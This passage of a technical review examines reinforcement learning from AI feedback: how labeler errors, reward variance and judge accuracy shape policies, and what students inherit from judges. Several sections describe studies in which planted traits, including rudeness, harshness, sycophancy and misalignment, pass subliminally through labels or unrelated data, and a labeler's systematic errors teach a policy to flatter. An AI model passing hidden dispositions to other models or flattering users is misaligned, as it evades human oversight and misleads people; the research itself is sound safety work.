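As long as $e$ is below one half, the labeler prefers the same response as people on average, but by a smaller margin. The margin over an even split is multiplied by $1-2e$, which is 0.56 at 78% agreement and 0.25 at 62.7%. If 80% of people prefer A to B, the labeler with 78% agreement picks A about 67% of the time, and the one with 62.7% agreement picks it about 58% of the time. A reward model that fits these rates exactly would score A above B by 0.70 and 0.31 respectively, compared with 1.39 if it learned from people.

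Random errors therefore mostly increase the number of labels needed. When preferences are fairly close, the number needed to detect them grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$. Compared with error-free labeling, that is about 3 times as many labels at 78% agreement and 16 times as many at 62.7%. By this estimate, 92,000 labels from the weaker labeler contain about as much information as 6,000 labels without random errors. AI labels are cheap enough that a developer might accept needing more of them.

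Systematic errors are different because their rate depends on what the answers are like. For example, a labeler might err on 10% of ordinary pairs but on 90% of pairs in which the worse answer is more flattering. If 15 of every 100 pairs are of the second kind, the labeler averages 8.5 errors on the ordinary pairs and 13.5 on the flattering ones, so its agreement is 78%, the same as before. But on the flattering pairs the factor $1-2e$ is −0.8, so the preference points the wrong way, and collecting more labels only reinforces the error in the reward model. The policy then learns to flatter, and such pairs become more common than they were in the test set.

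PaLM 2 XS may have made mostly harmless errors, because averaging the two orders weakens labels that reflect only position. Suppose XS gives answer A a probability of 0.1 when A comes first and 0.8 when A comes second. The average is 0.45, which counts as a preference for B, and so as a full error if people preferred A. But as a soft label, 0.45 is so close to 0.5 that it barely affects the reward model. This would explain how a labeler with such low agreement trained a decent policy, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

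### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be a poor teacher if it gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, capture this with reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards spread over the answers a policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to a prompt:

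$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which of two answers it scores higher, while the variance of its scores depends on how far apart they are. Take three equally likely answers that deserve rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A reward model that gives them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 is perfectly accurate, but its gaps are 40 times too small and its variance is 1,600 times too small.

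Razin and colleagues prove that the time training takes to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start of training}\big)^{-1/3}$$

In the example, this lower bound grows by a factor of about 12 because training adjusts the policy according to differences between rewards. If all the likely answers earn about the same reward, the gradient is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. The proof also shows that the gradient can't recover quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with it.

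Multiplying every reward by a constant also changes the variance, so developers often normalize rewards to a common scale. This reverses a uniform shrinkage like the one random label errors cause. It does not help when a reward model gives clearly different rewards to answers in general but not to the answers this policy tends to give. The same reward model can therefore work well for one policy and train another very slowly. Razin and colleagues also prove this for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer.

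They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using scores from another reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing any rankings. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five, and it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did.

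After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.940. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy should not be taken as a general rule. Razin and colleagues say that accurate reward models are not inherently bad for training a policy. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, since an inaccurate reward model eventually stops improving the true reward and may start to lower it.

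A second set of experiments used public reward models on several policies. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

Variance might also explain the reversal in Lee and colleagues' results. If writing a rationale made the labeler more decisive, the detailed prompt's reward model would have learned larger gaps between answers' scores, and the policy could have learned faster from it despite its lower accuracy. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by comparing the variance of the two reward models' scores on the starting policy's answers.

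### Benchmark scores stop predicting results

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) studied the same question with more reward models in *RewardBench 2*. For most prompts, their benchmark gives a reward model one good answer and three bad ones and checks whether the good one gets the highest score, so guessing scores 25%. They then used 17 reward models to train policies, each starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests.

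Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced about equally good ones. These policies performed about as well as one trained by DPO on the same preference data, which scored 60.3.

The reward model's compatibility with the policy mattered more than its benchmark score. Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, even though both families descend from the same base model. They also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different sets of prompts. For these reasons, some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark barely helped the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a good reward model rather than simply download the model.

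In ordinary RLAIF, the labeler can still come from another model family, because it only supplies the preferences. The developer can start the reward model from a relative of the policy, as Lee and colleagues did.

A reward model's accuracy predicts performance much better when nobody trains the policy. In best-of-N sampling, a fixed model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 answers, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance on downstream tests. This makes sense because picking the best answer requires only a correct ranking, whatever the size of the gaps between scores, and the policy never moves toward unfamiliar answers. Malik and colleagues scored their policies on tests of knowledge, mathematics and similar skills, without human raters, so the plateau may not hold for qualities such as tone.

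### Two direct tests from 2026

Two recent studies train policies on the verdicts of language-model judges and compare the judges' accuracy with the policies' performance. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing, where no program can check an answer. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it was correct 79% of the time. This judge labeled the pairs used to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and later rated the finished policies.

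The smaller judges were trained in two ways. Answer-only judges learned to give a verdict immediately by imitating the reference judge's labels. Thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. The policies were then trained by online DPO, in which the current policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare.

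Thinking judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached the higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess), or about a 67% win rate according to the reference judge. The uncertainty intervals excluded zero in five of the eight, but they do not account for variation between training runs.

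Further training can also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a thinking judge at several stages as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version at 79.2% trained a better policy than the final one.

They offer a short calculation to show how this could happen. In DPO, let $\Delta_\theta$ be how much more the policy favors the better answer over the worse one, relative to the starting model. If the judge gets the pair wrong, the gradient of the loss changes by

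$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta$$

The damage from an error depends on $\nabla_\theta\Delta_\theta$, which varies between pairs, so two judges with the same error rate can push the policy in different directions. Raychev and colleagues did not measure these gradients, so the calculation shows only a possible cause.

Accuracy still matters in these results. An off-the-shelf thinking judge with 4 billion parameters was right 60.0% of the time, and training raised this to about 83%. The policy trained with the improved judge peaked at 803, compared with 542 for the off-the-shelf judge's policy, although it later fell to 501. Larger judges also generally trained better policies, including judges larger than the policy. Big improvements in a judge seem to help, but small differences in accuracy are a poor guide to which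 of two good judges will train the better policy.

The main weakness is that the reference judge is itself an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family as the answer-only judges, so it may share their biases. When a different and larger Qwen3 model compared the policies, it picked the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The highly rated stories were also not necessarily good. In one setting, 94% of the answer-only policy's outputs opened with the same line.

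Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used questions in medicine and science. Each question comes with a rubric of weighted criteria. The judge decides how far an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total is the reward. They trained two small policies with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

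Ties are a problem for this method. In the extreme case of low reward variance, all eight answers earn the same reward, so none is above average and the policy learns nothing from the group. A judge that marks five equally weighted criteria true or false can give only six totals, so at least two of the eight answers must tie. Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 allows 51 totals. Zhang and colleagues measure the tie rate as the share of answer pairs within a group that receive identical rewards. If six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a rate of 53.6%.

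Switching from true/false verdicts to ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and gave better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings gave better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though the judge's measured accuracy fell in all four settings. That drop is hard to interpret because a rating one point away from the reference earns 90% credit, while true/false verdicts get no partial credit. Many of the policy gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

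A lower tie rate doesn't guarantee a better policy either. When GPT-OSS-20B judged one of the medical policies with true/false verdicts and no explanation, 69.4% of pairs tied, compared with 34.8% when it wrote a critique first. The resulting policies scored almost the same, 0.262 and 0.261 on one medical test and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other.

In Zhang and colleagues' other two comparisons, the more accurate way of labeling mostly trained the better policy too, although they emphasize the cases where it did not. Judging all the criteria in one call, instead of one at a time, lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and gave better policies in only 6 of 16 cases. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and the best policy in 12 of 16. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded all these policies, without human raters.

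Three studies varied whether the judge reasons before its verdict, and their results differ. Lee and colleagues found that asking for a rationale first improved both agreement with people and the trained policy. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, judges that reasoned first were more accurate but usually produced worse policies. Zhang and colleagues found that putting the critique after the verdict usually worked better, especially with a weaker judge, perhaps because a bad critique written first can distort the verdict. Each study also changed the instructions, the training method or the output format, so none isolates the effect of reasoning on how well a judge trains a policy.

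### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would train the same starting policy separately with each of many labelers, then have people judge the trained policies. Only the labels would change between runs, while the answer pairs, the reward model's starting checkpoint and the KL penalty would stay the same.

Some of the labelers should be ordinary models of different sizes and families, and others should be deliberately corrupted versions of a single good labeler. One set of corrupted labels would reverse that labeler's choices at random, lowering its agreement with people to 75%, 70% and 65%. A second set could reach the same rates by favoring, say, the longer answer. Comparing the two sets at each rate would show whether the kind of error matters when the number of errors is the same. The researchers would also record reward variance and measure agreement on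 both the original pairs and the policy's own answers during training.

Twelve labelers with three training runs each would produce 36 policies to evaluate. If people compared 2,000 answers from each policy with the SFT model's, the sampling error on each win rate would be about one percentage point. At Lee and colleagues' 2023 price of $0.67 per comparison, those 72,000 judgments would cost about $48,000, or three times that with three raters per item. Training would cost extra, but a well-funded laboratory could afford the human evaluation.

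If agreement matters, the win rates should rise steadily with it. If the kind of error matters too, the win rates for the randomly corrupted and biased sets should differ, probably by more as training continues. If the win rates level off above some moderate agreement rate, as Malik and colleagues' results suggest they might, developers could use the cheapest labeler that reaches that rate and spend the savings on finding its systematic errors.

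## What a policy inherits from its labeler besides measured preferences

A labeler's high rate of agreement with people is weak evidence about its own values. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026), a study of judges for deployed chatbots, distinguishes the two by using "human alignment" only for agreement with human ratings on a particular task. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the policy inherits the labeler's values and faults.

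The evidence that a policy inherits more from its labeler than the measured preferences is uneven. A few experiments test this directly by training a policy with reinforcement learning on a judge's scores. More experiments fine-tune a model on another model's text or preference labels. Many others examine only the judge's verdicts, which can show a fault that a policy might learn, but not that any policy has learned it.

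### Position, length and style

Position bias is common in labelers, but a policy can hardly inherit it, because the policy writes one answer at a time and a single answer has no position. The bias instead harms training by making the labels less reliable. It was strongest in PaLM 2 XS, the smallest labeler, and Lee and colleagues compensated by showing the labeler each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the resulting preferences.

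A small model shows what the averaging removes. Let $d$ be the labeler's real preference for answer A, in log-odds, and let $b$ be the pull of the first position. The labeler's log-odds for A are then $d+b$ when A comes first and $d-b$ when it comes second, and the averaged label is

$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(d+b)+\sigma(d-b)\big]$$

This is above one half exactly when $d$ is positive, however large $b$ is, so the label always points the right way. But it shrinks. With $d=1$, the label is 0.73 if there is no position bias and 0.55 if $b=3$. (Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover $d$ exactly, as long as the pull really is the same for both answers.)

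Averaging over the two answer orders does not change $d$. If half of the labeler's preference for A comes from A being longer or more confident in tone, that half remains after averaging. Unlike position, length is a property of the answer, so the policy can learn to produce it.

Policies do learn to write longer outputs, as the summaries from the RLAIF and RLHF policies showed. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues also report that on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of feedback meaningfully improved on SFT after correcting for length. This evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which makes it the strongest kind, but it doesn't show that the effect is specific to AI labelers, since human labels had the same effect.

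Much of the evidence on formatting and other matters of style comes from judges' verdicts alone. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge partly on examples that varied the order, length, formatting or source model of the answers while keeping their meaning. The full training raised the judge's agreement with human annotators on one test set from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the stage aimed at biases related to these features, agreement still reached 75.7%, so a developer who tracked only the agreement rate would barely notice whether that stage had run.

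### A judge's taste for its own family's text

Language models tend to favor text from their own model family, and a student model trained by one of them may learn to write similar text. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned separate copies of the smaller models Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

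The preference leakage score for a pair of judges measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If the students are evenly matched, a score of 20% means that each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives it 40%. For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini (roughly 62 to 38), 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1%, or effectively no leakage, for GPT-4o and Llama.

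The bias is larger when the teacher and judge are more closely related. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as teachers, the score fell to 8.9% when closely related models were the judges, and to 2.8% when the judges were older models from the same two families.

Most of this experiment concerns models trained on a teacher's text, which RLAIF does not use. In a variant closer to RLAIF, GPT-4o and Gemini only labeled which of two answers they preferred, and the students trained on those labels by DPO. The score was then 5.2%, equivalent to a split of about 53 to 47 between evenly matched students. Labels seem to carry much less of a judge's taste than text does, although Li and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning.

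Style and formatting account for much of the effect. In a later run, the score for the GPT and Gemini students was 17.5%. Rewriting the answers to neutralize their style cut it to 9.0%, and neutralizing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. The judges recognized their own students' answers no better than chance, although a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognizes the author would therefore be a poor safeguard.

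The main experiment had no human raters, so it shows that the students acquired something their teachers favor, but not that their answers got worse. That is partly the aim of RLAIF, since training is supposed to raise the scores the labeler gives. But if a model related to the labeler grades the finished policy, it may count the same mannerisms as quality again. Lee and colleagues' main results avoid this problem because people did the final rating.

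### Values from the reward model's own base

The reward model in ordinary RLAIF also begins as a language model and has biases of its own. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

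They then compared words for agency (success, ability, freedom) with words for communion (love, family, friendship), using lists that psychologists had validated. The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. On average, five of Gemma's ten top-scoring words were about communion and none were about agency, while 3.67 of Llama's were about communion and 2.33 were about agency.

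The difference was already there in the language models underneath. The formula for the policy that RLHF aims at can run backwards: given two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, one can solve for the reward that would turn the first into the second,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. Christian and colleagues weighted the log ratio by how likely the two models were to use each word, so that words neither would ever say did not dominate. The reward that turns a small Gemma into a small Llama then scores "Freedom" highest and, apart from a formatting symbol, "Love" lowest.

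Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical data to test whether preference data would remove the gap. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, then stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a gap remained between each model and one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Lee and colleagues' datasets were all smaller than that, though the threshold may not carry over to PaLM 2. Christian and colleagues also trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and may limit how far a reward model can move from its base.

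This evidence covers only reward scores, mostly for one-word answers. The study did not include training a policy on these reward models, so we don't know how much of the difference would appear in a chatbot's ordinary replies. The results do mean that a developer who has carefully vetted the labeler has vetted only one of the two models that shape the reward.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

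Unlike the channels described so far, subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, may leave no mark in the answers that a reader could in principle notice. In their experiment, as summarized in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a prompt tells the teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, and the teacher then continues lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes names cats as its favorite animal or starts an answer with "Purrfect!", although its training data never mentions cats. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, so it may depend on the method of fine-tuning.

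A teacher can pass on preferences through labels as well as text. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a teacher with a planted visual preference supplied only numerical labels for an unrelated task, and a student that started from the same reference model picked up part of the preference. In one test, the teacher's planted preference was for pandas. After all animal names were removed, the student's wording was closer to the teacher's on 168 examples, and a control student's was closer on 71.

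Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, adapted the experiment to AI feedback. A neutral student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five number lists for each prompt, and a copy of the same model, prompted to love a certain animal, acted as the judge. Each list's score was its log probability under the animal-loving prompt minus its log probability under a neutral one. The researchers paired the highest-scoring list, as the winner, with the lowest-scoring list, as the loser, and trained the student on these pairs with DPO. As a check, they trained a second student on the same pairs with winners and losers swapped.

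They also tried a pairwise judge, which chose between two lists. It worked almost exactly like Lee and colleagues' labeler. The table shows the share of 50 questions on which the first student assigned the target animal a higher probability than the student with exchanged labels. With no transfer, the share should be around 50%.

| Judge | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in log probabilities | 82% | 96% | 52% |
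| Pairwise, love of the animal in the prompt | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Pairwise, love of the animal trained in and in the prompt | 2% | 84% | 62% |
| Pairwise, love of the animal trained in only | 0% | 58% | 70% |

The log-probability judge passed on a preference for cats and lions, but the pairwise judge did so erratically, even though it was prompted to choose whichever list better reflected its inner preferences. Magistrali and colleagues read the second row as a failure to transfer. A score of 0% is stranger than a failure to transfer, because the student moved the wrong way on every question. The 50 questions are variations on one question put to a single pair of trained models, so a chance difference between two training runs could produce 0% or 100%, and the 96% score calls for the same caution.

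### A planted trait in reinforcement learning

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) trained two student models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, with reinforcement learning and repeated the runs many times. The students wrote lists of invented syllables or of numbers. The judge was the student's own base model with a planted preference for one animal, and the reward was the log probability the judge assigned to the student's list. Each run was paired with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. Most of what a student learns is the same under either judge, so the difference between paired runs isolates the effect of the preference.

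Kim and Choi explain the transfer with an approximation for one step of GRPO. Let $B$ measure how strongly the student favors one animal's name over the other's. Then

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A(c_i)\,k(c_i)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A(c_i)$ is the score of attempt $c_i$, standardized within its group, and $k(c_i)$ measures how far training toward that attempt also raises $B$. Suppose a judge's love of elephants adds 0.1 to the score of a string with $k=2$ and takes 0.1 from one with $k=-2$. The student's preference for elephants rises by $0.4\,\eta$. If the same love shows up on strings with $k$ near zero, nothing happens, and if it lands on them the other way round, the student moves away from elephants.

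The signals were ordinary scoring biases. Judges gave higher scores to syllables that shared letters with the animal's name, and the animal in a judge's prompt also made it favor larger or smaller numbers. Of the 48 combinations of student, animal pair, list type and method of planting the trait, two failed a preliminary check and 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, all toward the judge's animal. In two of these combinations, Kim and Choi also gave both twins the average of the two judges' scores. The students trained just as far but the transfer disappeared, which is good evidence that the judge's trait caused it.

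The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve combinations. The animal that students named shifted in only two of them, and those shifts were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Transfer also depended on a close match between judge and student. Kim and Choi detected none with judges from the other model family, or with 8-billion-parameter judges, including one from the student's own family. A policy that learns from its own checkpoint may therefore be more likely to pick up traits this way than one with a larger labeler. But ordinary text can carry a trait in more ways. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO on selected subsets of a real preference dataset made several different student models more sycophantic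 or more misaligned than DPO on random subsets did.

### Aligned labeler, therefore aligned policy?

It is tempting to reason that a labeler with good values will train a policy with good values. This can fail in both directions.

A student can pick up bad dispositions from its judge without anyone noticing. Kim and Choi gave judges a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive, paired each with a judge that loved being polite, gentle or neutral, and again let them score only syllables and numbers. By the end of training, six of twelve combinations showed a shift in how the student described its own manner, four of them in the judge's direction. A judge that loved harshness had the largest effect. The corresponding change in the students' choices was at most one percentage point, so the result is stronger evidence that dispositions can transfer this way than that the transfer is dangerous at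 this scale.

A labeler's good dispositions can also fail to transfer to the student, or transfer in reverse. In one combination, the neutral judge's student ended up more inclined to call itself persuasive than the student of the judge that loved persuasion, though the difference initially ran the other way. Kim and Choi also changed "You love" to "You hate" in the animal prompts, and the judge's preferences among numbers stayed largely the same. At least in that setting, part of what the judge passed on was an association with the animal's name, and hardly a value.

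Good values might also fail to transfer for simpler reasons. If every training prompt is a Reddit post to summarize, a labeler's firm opposition to fraud will hardly ever affect which answer scores higher. A labeler that cares about honesty but can't tell an invented detail from a real one can't reward the honest summary.

Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback made their policy's answers harmless far more often, which is a reason not to be too pessimistic. A labeler's standard can clearly carry over to the policy when the prompts call for it. But the labeling prompt had told PaLM 2 L to choose the safer answer. The policy learned the standard in those instructions, as the labeler applied it, so the result is little evidence of what PaLM 2 L would have favored without them.

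### What a written standard can and cannot reveal

Supporters of constitutions and rubrics can use that last point in their favor. People can read, object to and change the written instructions a labeler follows, which they cannot do with the unwritten standards of several hundred raters. Written instructions also make some errors easier to trace, since a bad label may come from a badly worded principle.

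A policy learns from the scores the labeler gives, which can differ from the scores the developer wanted when writing the rubric. If a rubric asks for a "clear" summary, the labeler still decides how much confidence or formatting counts as clear. The labeler may also favor the style of its own model family, which the rubric's text wouldn't reveal. Kim and Choi stress that the rudeness their student models picked up appeared in no rubric, but their judges had no rubric to follow, so the experiment can't show whether a good one would have suppressed the trait.

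Checking the scores themselves works better. Before training, Kim and Choi measured whether each planted disposition showed up in the judge's scores on the student's own attempts, and how closely those scores aligned with the student's $k$. The three combinations with the weakest alignment showed no transfer, and the other nine initially moved in the predicted direction. The method needs access to the student's gradients and a list of dispositions to look for, so it would miss any disposition not on the list.

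Human labels offer another check. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses them during training to correct systematic differences between a judge's preferences and people's, but it can only correct differences that the human comparisons reveal. One round of checking may not be enough, because a fixed judge can agree less with people when the material it judges changes. Kleinkop and colleagues call this judge drift. In RLAIF, the material changes throughout training because the policy's answers change.

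### The missing test

Kim and Choi came close to the experiment needed to answer this question. They planted a known trait in a judge, trained a policy by reinforcement learning and measured the policy. None of these studies has tested a planted trait in ordinary RLAIF, with a labeler that follows a rubric, a reward model trained on the labeler's choices, real prompts and people rating the result.

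Such a test could plant one bad trait, such as deference to whatever opinion the user has stated, and one good trait, such as readiness to admit uncertainty. Researchers would pair each labeler with one that has the opposite trait, matching the two on how often they agree with people on the standard test pairs. They would first confirm that each labeler has its trait. The labelers should include the policy's own checkpoint, a larger model from the same family and a model from another family. Researchers should also vary the reward model's base separately, given what Christian and colleagues found.

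Half the runs would use prompts where the trait can show, such as questions in which the user gives an opinion, and half would use prompts where it can't, such as requests to summarize recipes. Everything else should stay fixed within a pair of runs. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for removing biases from reward models, sets up its GRPO comparisons this way, and has an independent model rate verbosity, unsupported confidence and sycophancy separately from quality. A control from *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) would also help. It checks unrelated prompts, such as arithmetic, to make sure training hasn't just made the target word more likely everywhere.

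The main practical difficulty is the number of runs. Kim and Choi needed 40 pairs for each combination of student and disposition, which is manageable with a 1-billion-parameter student but would take a lot of compute with a large one. Effects on relevant prompts should be larger, so detecting them should take fewer pairs.

If the deferential labeler makes the policy deferential only through its labels on prompts where users state opinions, a careful audit of those labels could find the problem before training. If training on its labels for recipe prompts also makes the policy deferential, reading the labels will not help much, and the choice of labeler matters even for tasks that seem unrelated to values. If the policy does not pick up a labeler's readiness to admit uncertainty, even from prompts that call for it, developers will have to train and test that quality in the policy directly,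 however good the labeler is.

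## Why a model's own judgments can improve it, and where the gain should stop

In strict self-improvement, the judge is the same checkpoint as the starting policy, so the model trains on its own answers and its own verdicts. Let $W$ be the facts that decide which answers are good, $\theta_0$ the starting model, $D$ the answers and verdicts it produces, and $\theta_1$ the model trained on them. Each of these depends on $W$ only through the one before it, so the data-processing inequality gives

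$$I(W;\theta_1)\le I(W;D)\le I(W;\theta_0)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Sampling many different answers doesn't get around this, because random numbers are unrelated to $W$.

The inequality holds only if the loop is closed. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) lists things that open it, such as a verifier, an environment or any other outside signal that carries information about $W$. By that standard, few real training runs are completely closed, because people write the training questions and the judge's rubric, and an engineer who keeps whichever checkpoint scores best on a benchmark adds a little information about that benchmark's answers.

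Mutual information also doesn't account for how much computation it takes to use information. A chess player who knows only the rules can get better by working out what follows from them, and a model can likewise improve without gaining information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes this argument for any observer with limited computing power, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts a version of it, though it is far more skeptical about self-improvement. A model that labels its own answers does the useful computation when it judges them.

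### Filtering answers with an imperfect judge

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 40% of the time. It writes many answers to each question and judges them, accepting 80% of the right ones (the true-positive rate) and 30% of the wrong ones (the false-positive rate). Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so 32/50 = 64% of the accepted answers are right. If the model learns to match the accuracy of the accepted answers, its own accuracy rises from 40% to 64% without anyone telling it which answers were right.

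With accuracy $p$, true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$, the accuracy $p'$ of the accepted answers satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

Only the ratio of the two rates matters. If they are equal, the accepted answers are no better than the rest and the model gains nothing. A judge that rejects most good answers can still be very useful, as long as it rejects bad ones even more often. With $t=0.2$ and $f=0.02$, the accepted answers are right 87% of the time, but the model must discard 91% of its answers.

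Training on the accepted answers can help only if the model sometimes gets the same question right and sometimes wrong. If it always gets the same 40% of the questions right and the rest wrong, the accepted answers are still 64% right, because the judge rejects a larger share of the answers to the questions the model gets wrong. But on any single question, the accepted answers are exactly as good as the rejected ones, so training on them won't improve the model's answers.

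Now repeat the process with the new model, which is right 64% of the time. The result depends on what has happened to the judge's error rates:

| True-positive rate, round two | False-positive rate, round two | Accuracy after round two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 (unchanged) | 83% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 61% |

If the judge's acceptance rates never changed, accuracy would reach 93% after the third round and 97% after the fourth, and would keep climbing toward 100%, even though the judge is wrong about a quarter of the time on the original answers. But the wrong answers that survive a round are the ones the judge accepted. If it always accepts the same 30% of wrong answers and always rejects the others, it will accept every wrong answer left after round one again. The same goes for the right answers, so both rates are now 1 and further rounds don't improve accuracy.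 If the judge's errors were random, further rounds could still help. Real judges presumably make errors of both kinds, and hard training against a judge can make its rates even worse.

### How large the gap is in practice

The gain in this example, 24 percentage points, is what Song and colleagues call the generation-verification gap. For a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$, they define it as

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

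Here $J$ is the average true quality of the answers, $\hat u_g$ is the verifier's score, and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is the generator with its answers to each prompt reweighted by a function $w$ of that score. In the example, $w$ is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest. The relative gap divides the gain on each prompt by the distance to a perfect score. If every question is like the one above, the relative gap is 24/60, or 40%.

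Song and colleagues measured the gap before any training, by sampling 128 answers to each question and having the model judge each one. This avoids counting gains that have other causes, which a before-and-after comparison can include. In their own training runs, two models improved by more than the gap could explain, because fine-tuning had also taught them to put answers in the format the benchmark expected.

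On mathematics, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute, at least when the model reasoned in writing before giving a score. The absolute gap showed no such trend. In tests that paired different models, the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator, since a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. So if a policy improves while its judge stays the same, the judge's feedback should help less and less.

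On trivia questions, the gap was nearly zero at every model size. Qwen-2 72B, the largest model in its family, answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed that by less than a third of a percentage point. This makes sense if recognizing the right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 from about 9% to 26%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than solving one. Song and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus. Whatever the reason, a task being easier to check than to solve doesn't help a model that can't do the checking.

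A single prompt may also elicit only part of a model's ability to judge answers. When Song and colleagues kept only answers that passed three different kinds of self-check, the gap for Qwen-2 7B was 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the best check alone.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues make their idea of sharpening precise with a self-reward $r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)$, which can be any score computed from the model itself. A sharpened model is one that gives, for each prompt, roughly the answer with the highest self-reward:

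$$\hat\pi(x)\approx\arg\max_y\, r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)$$

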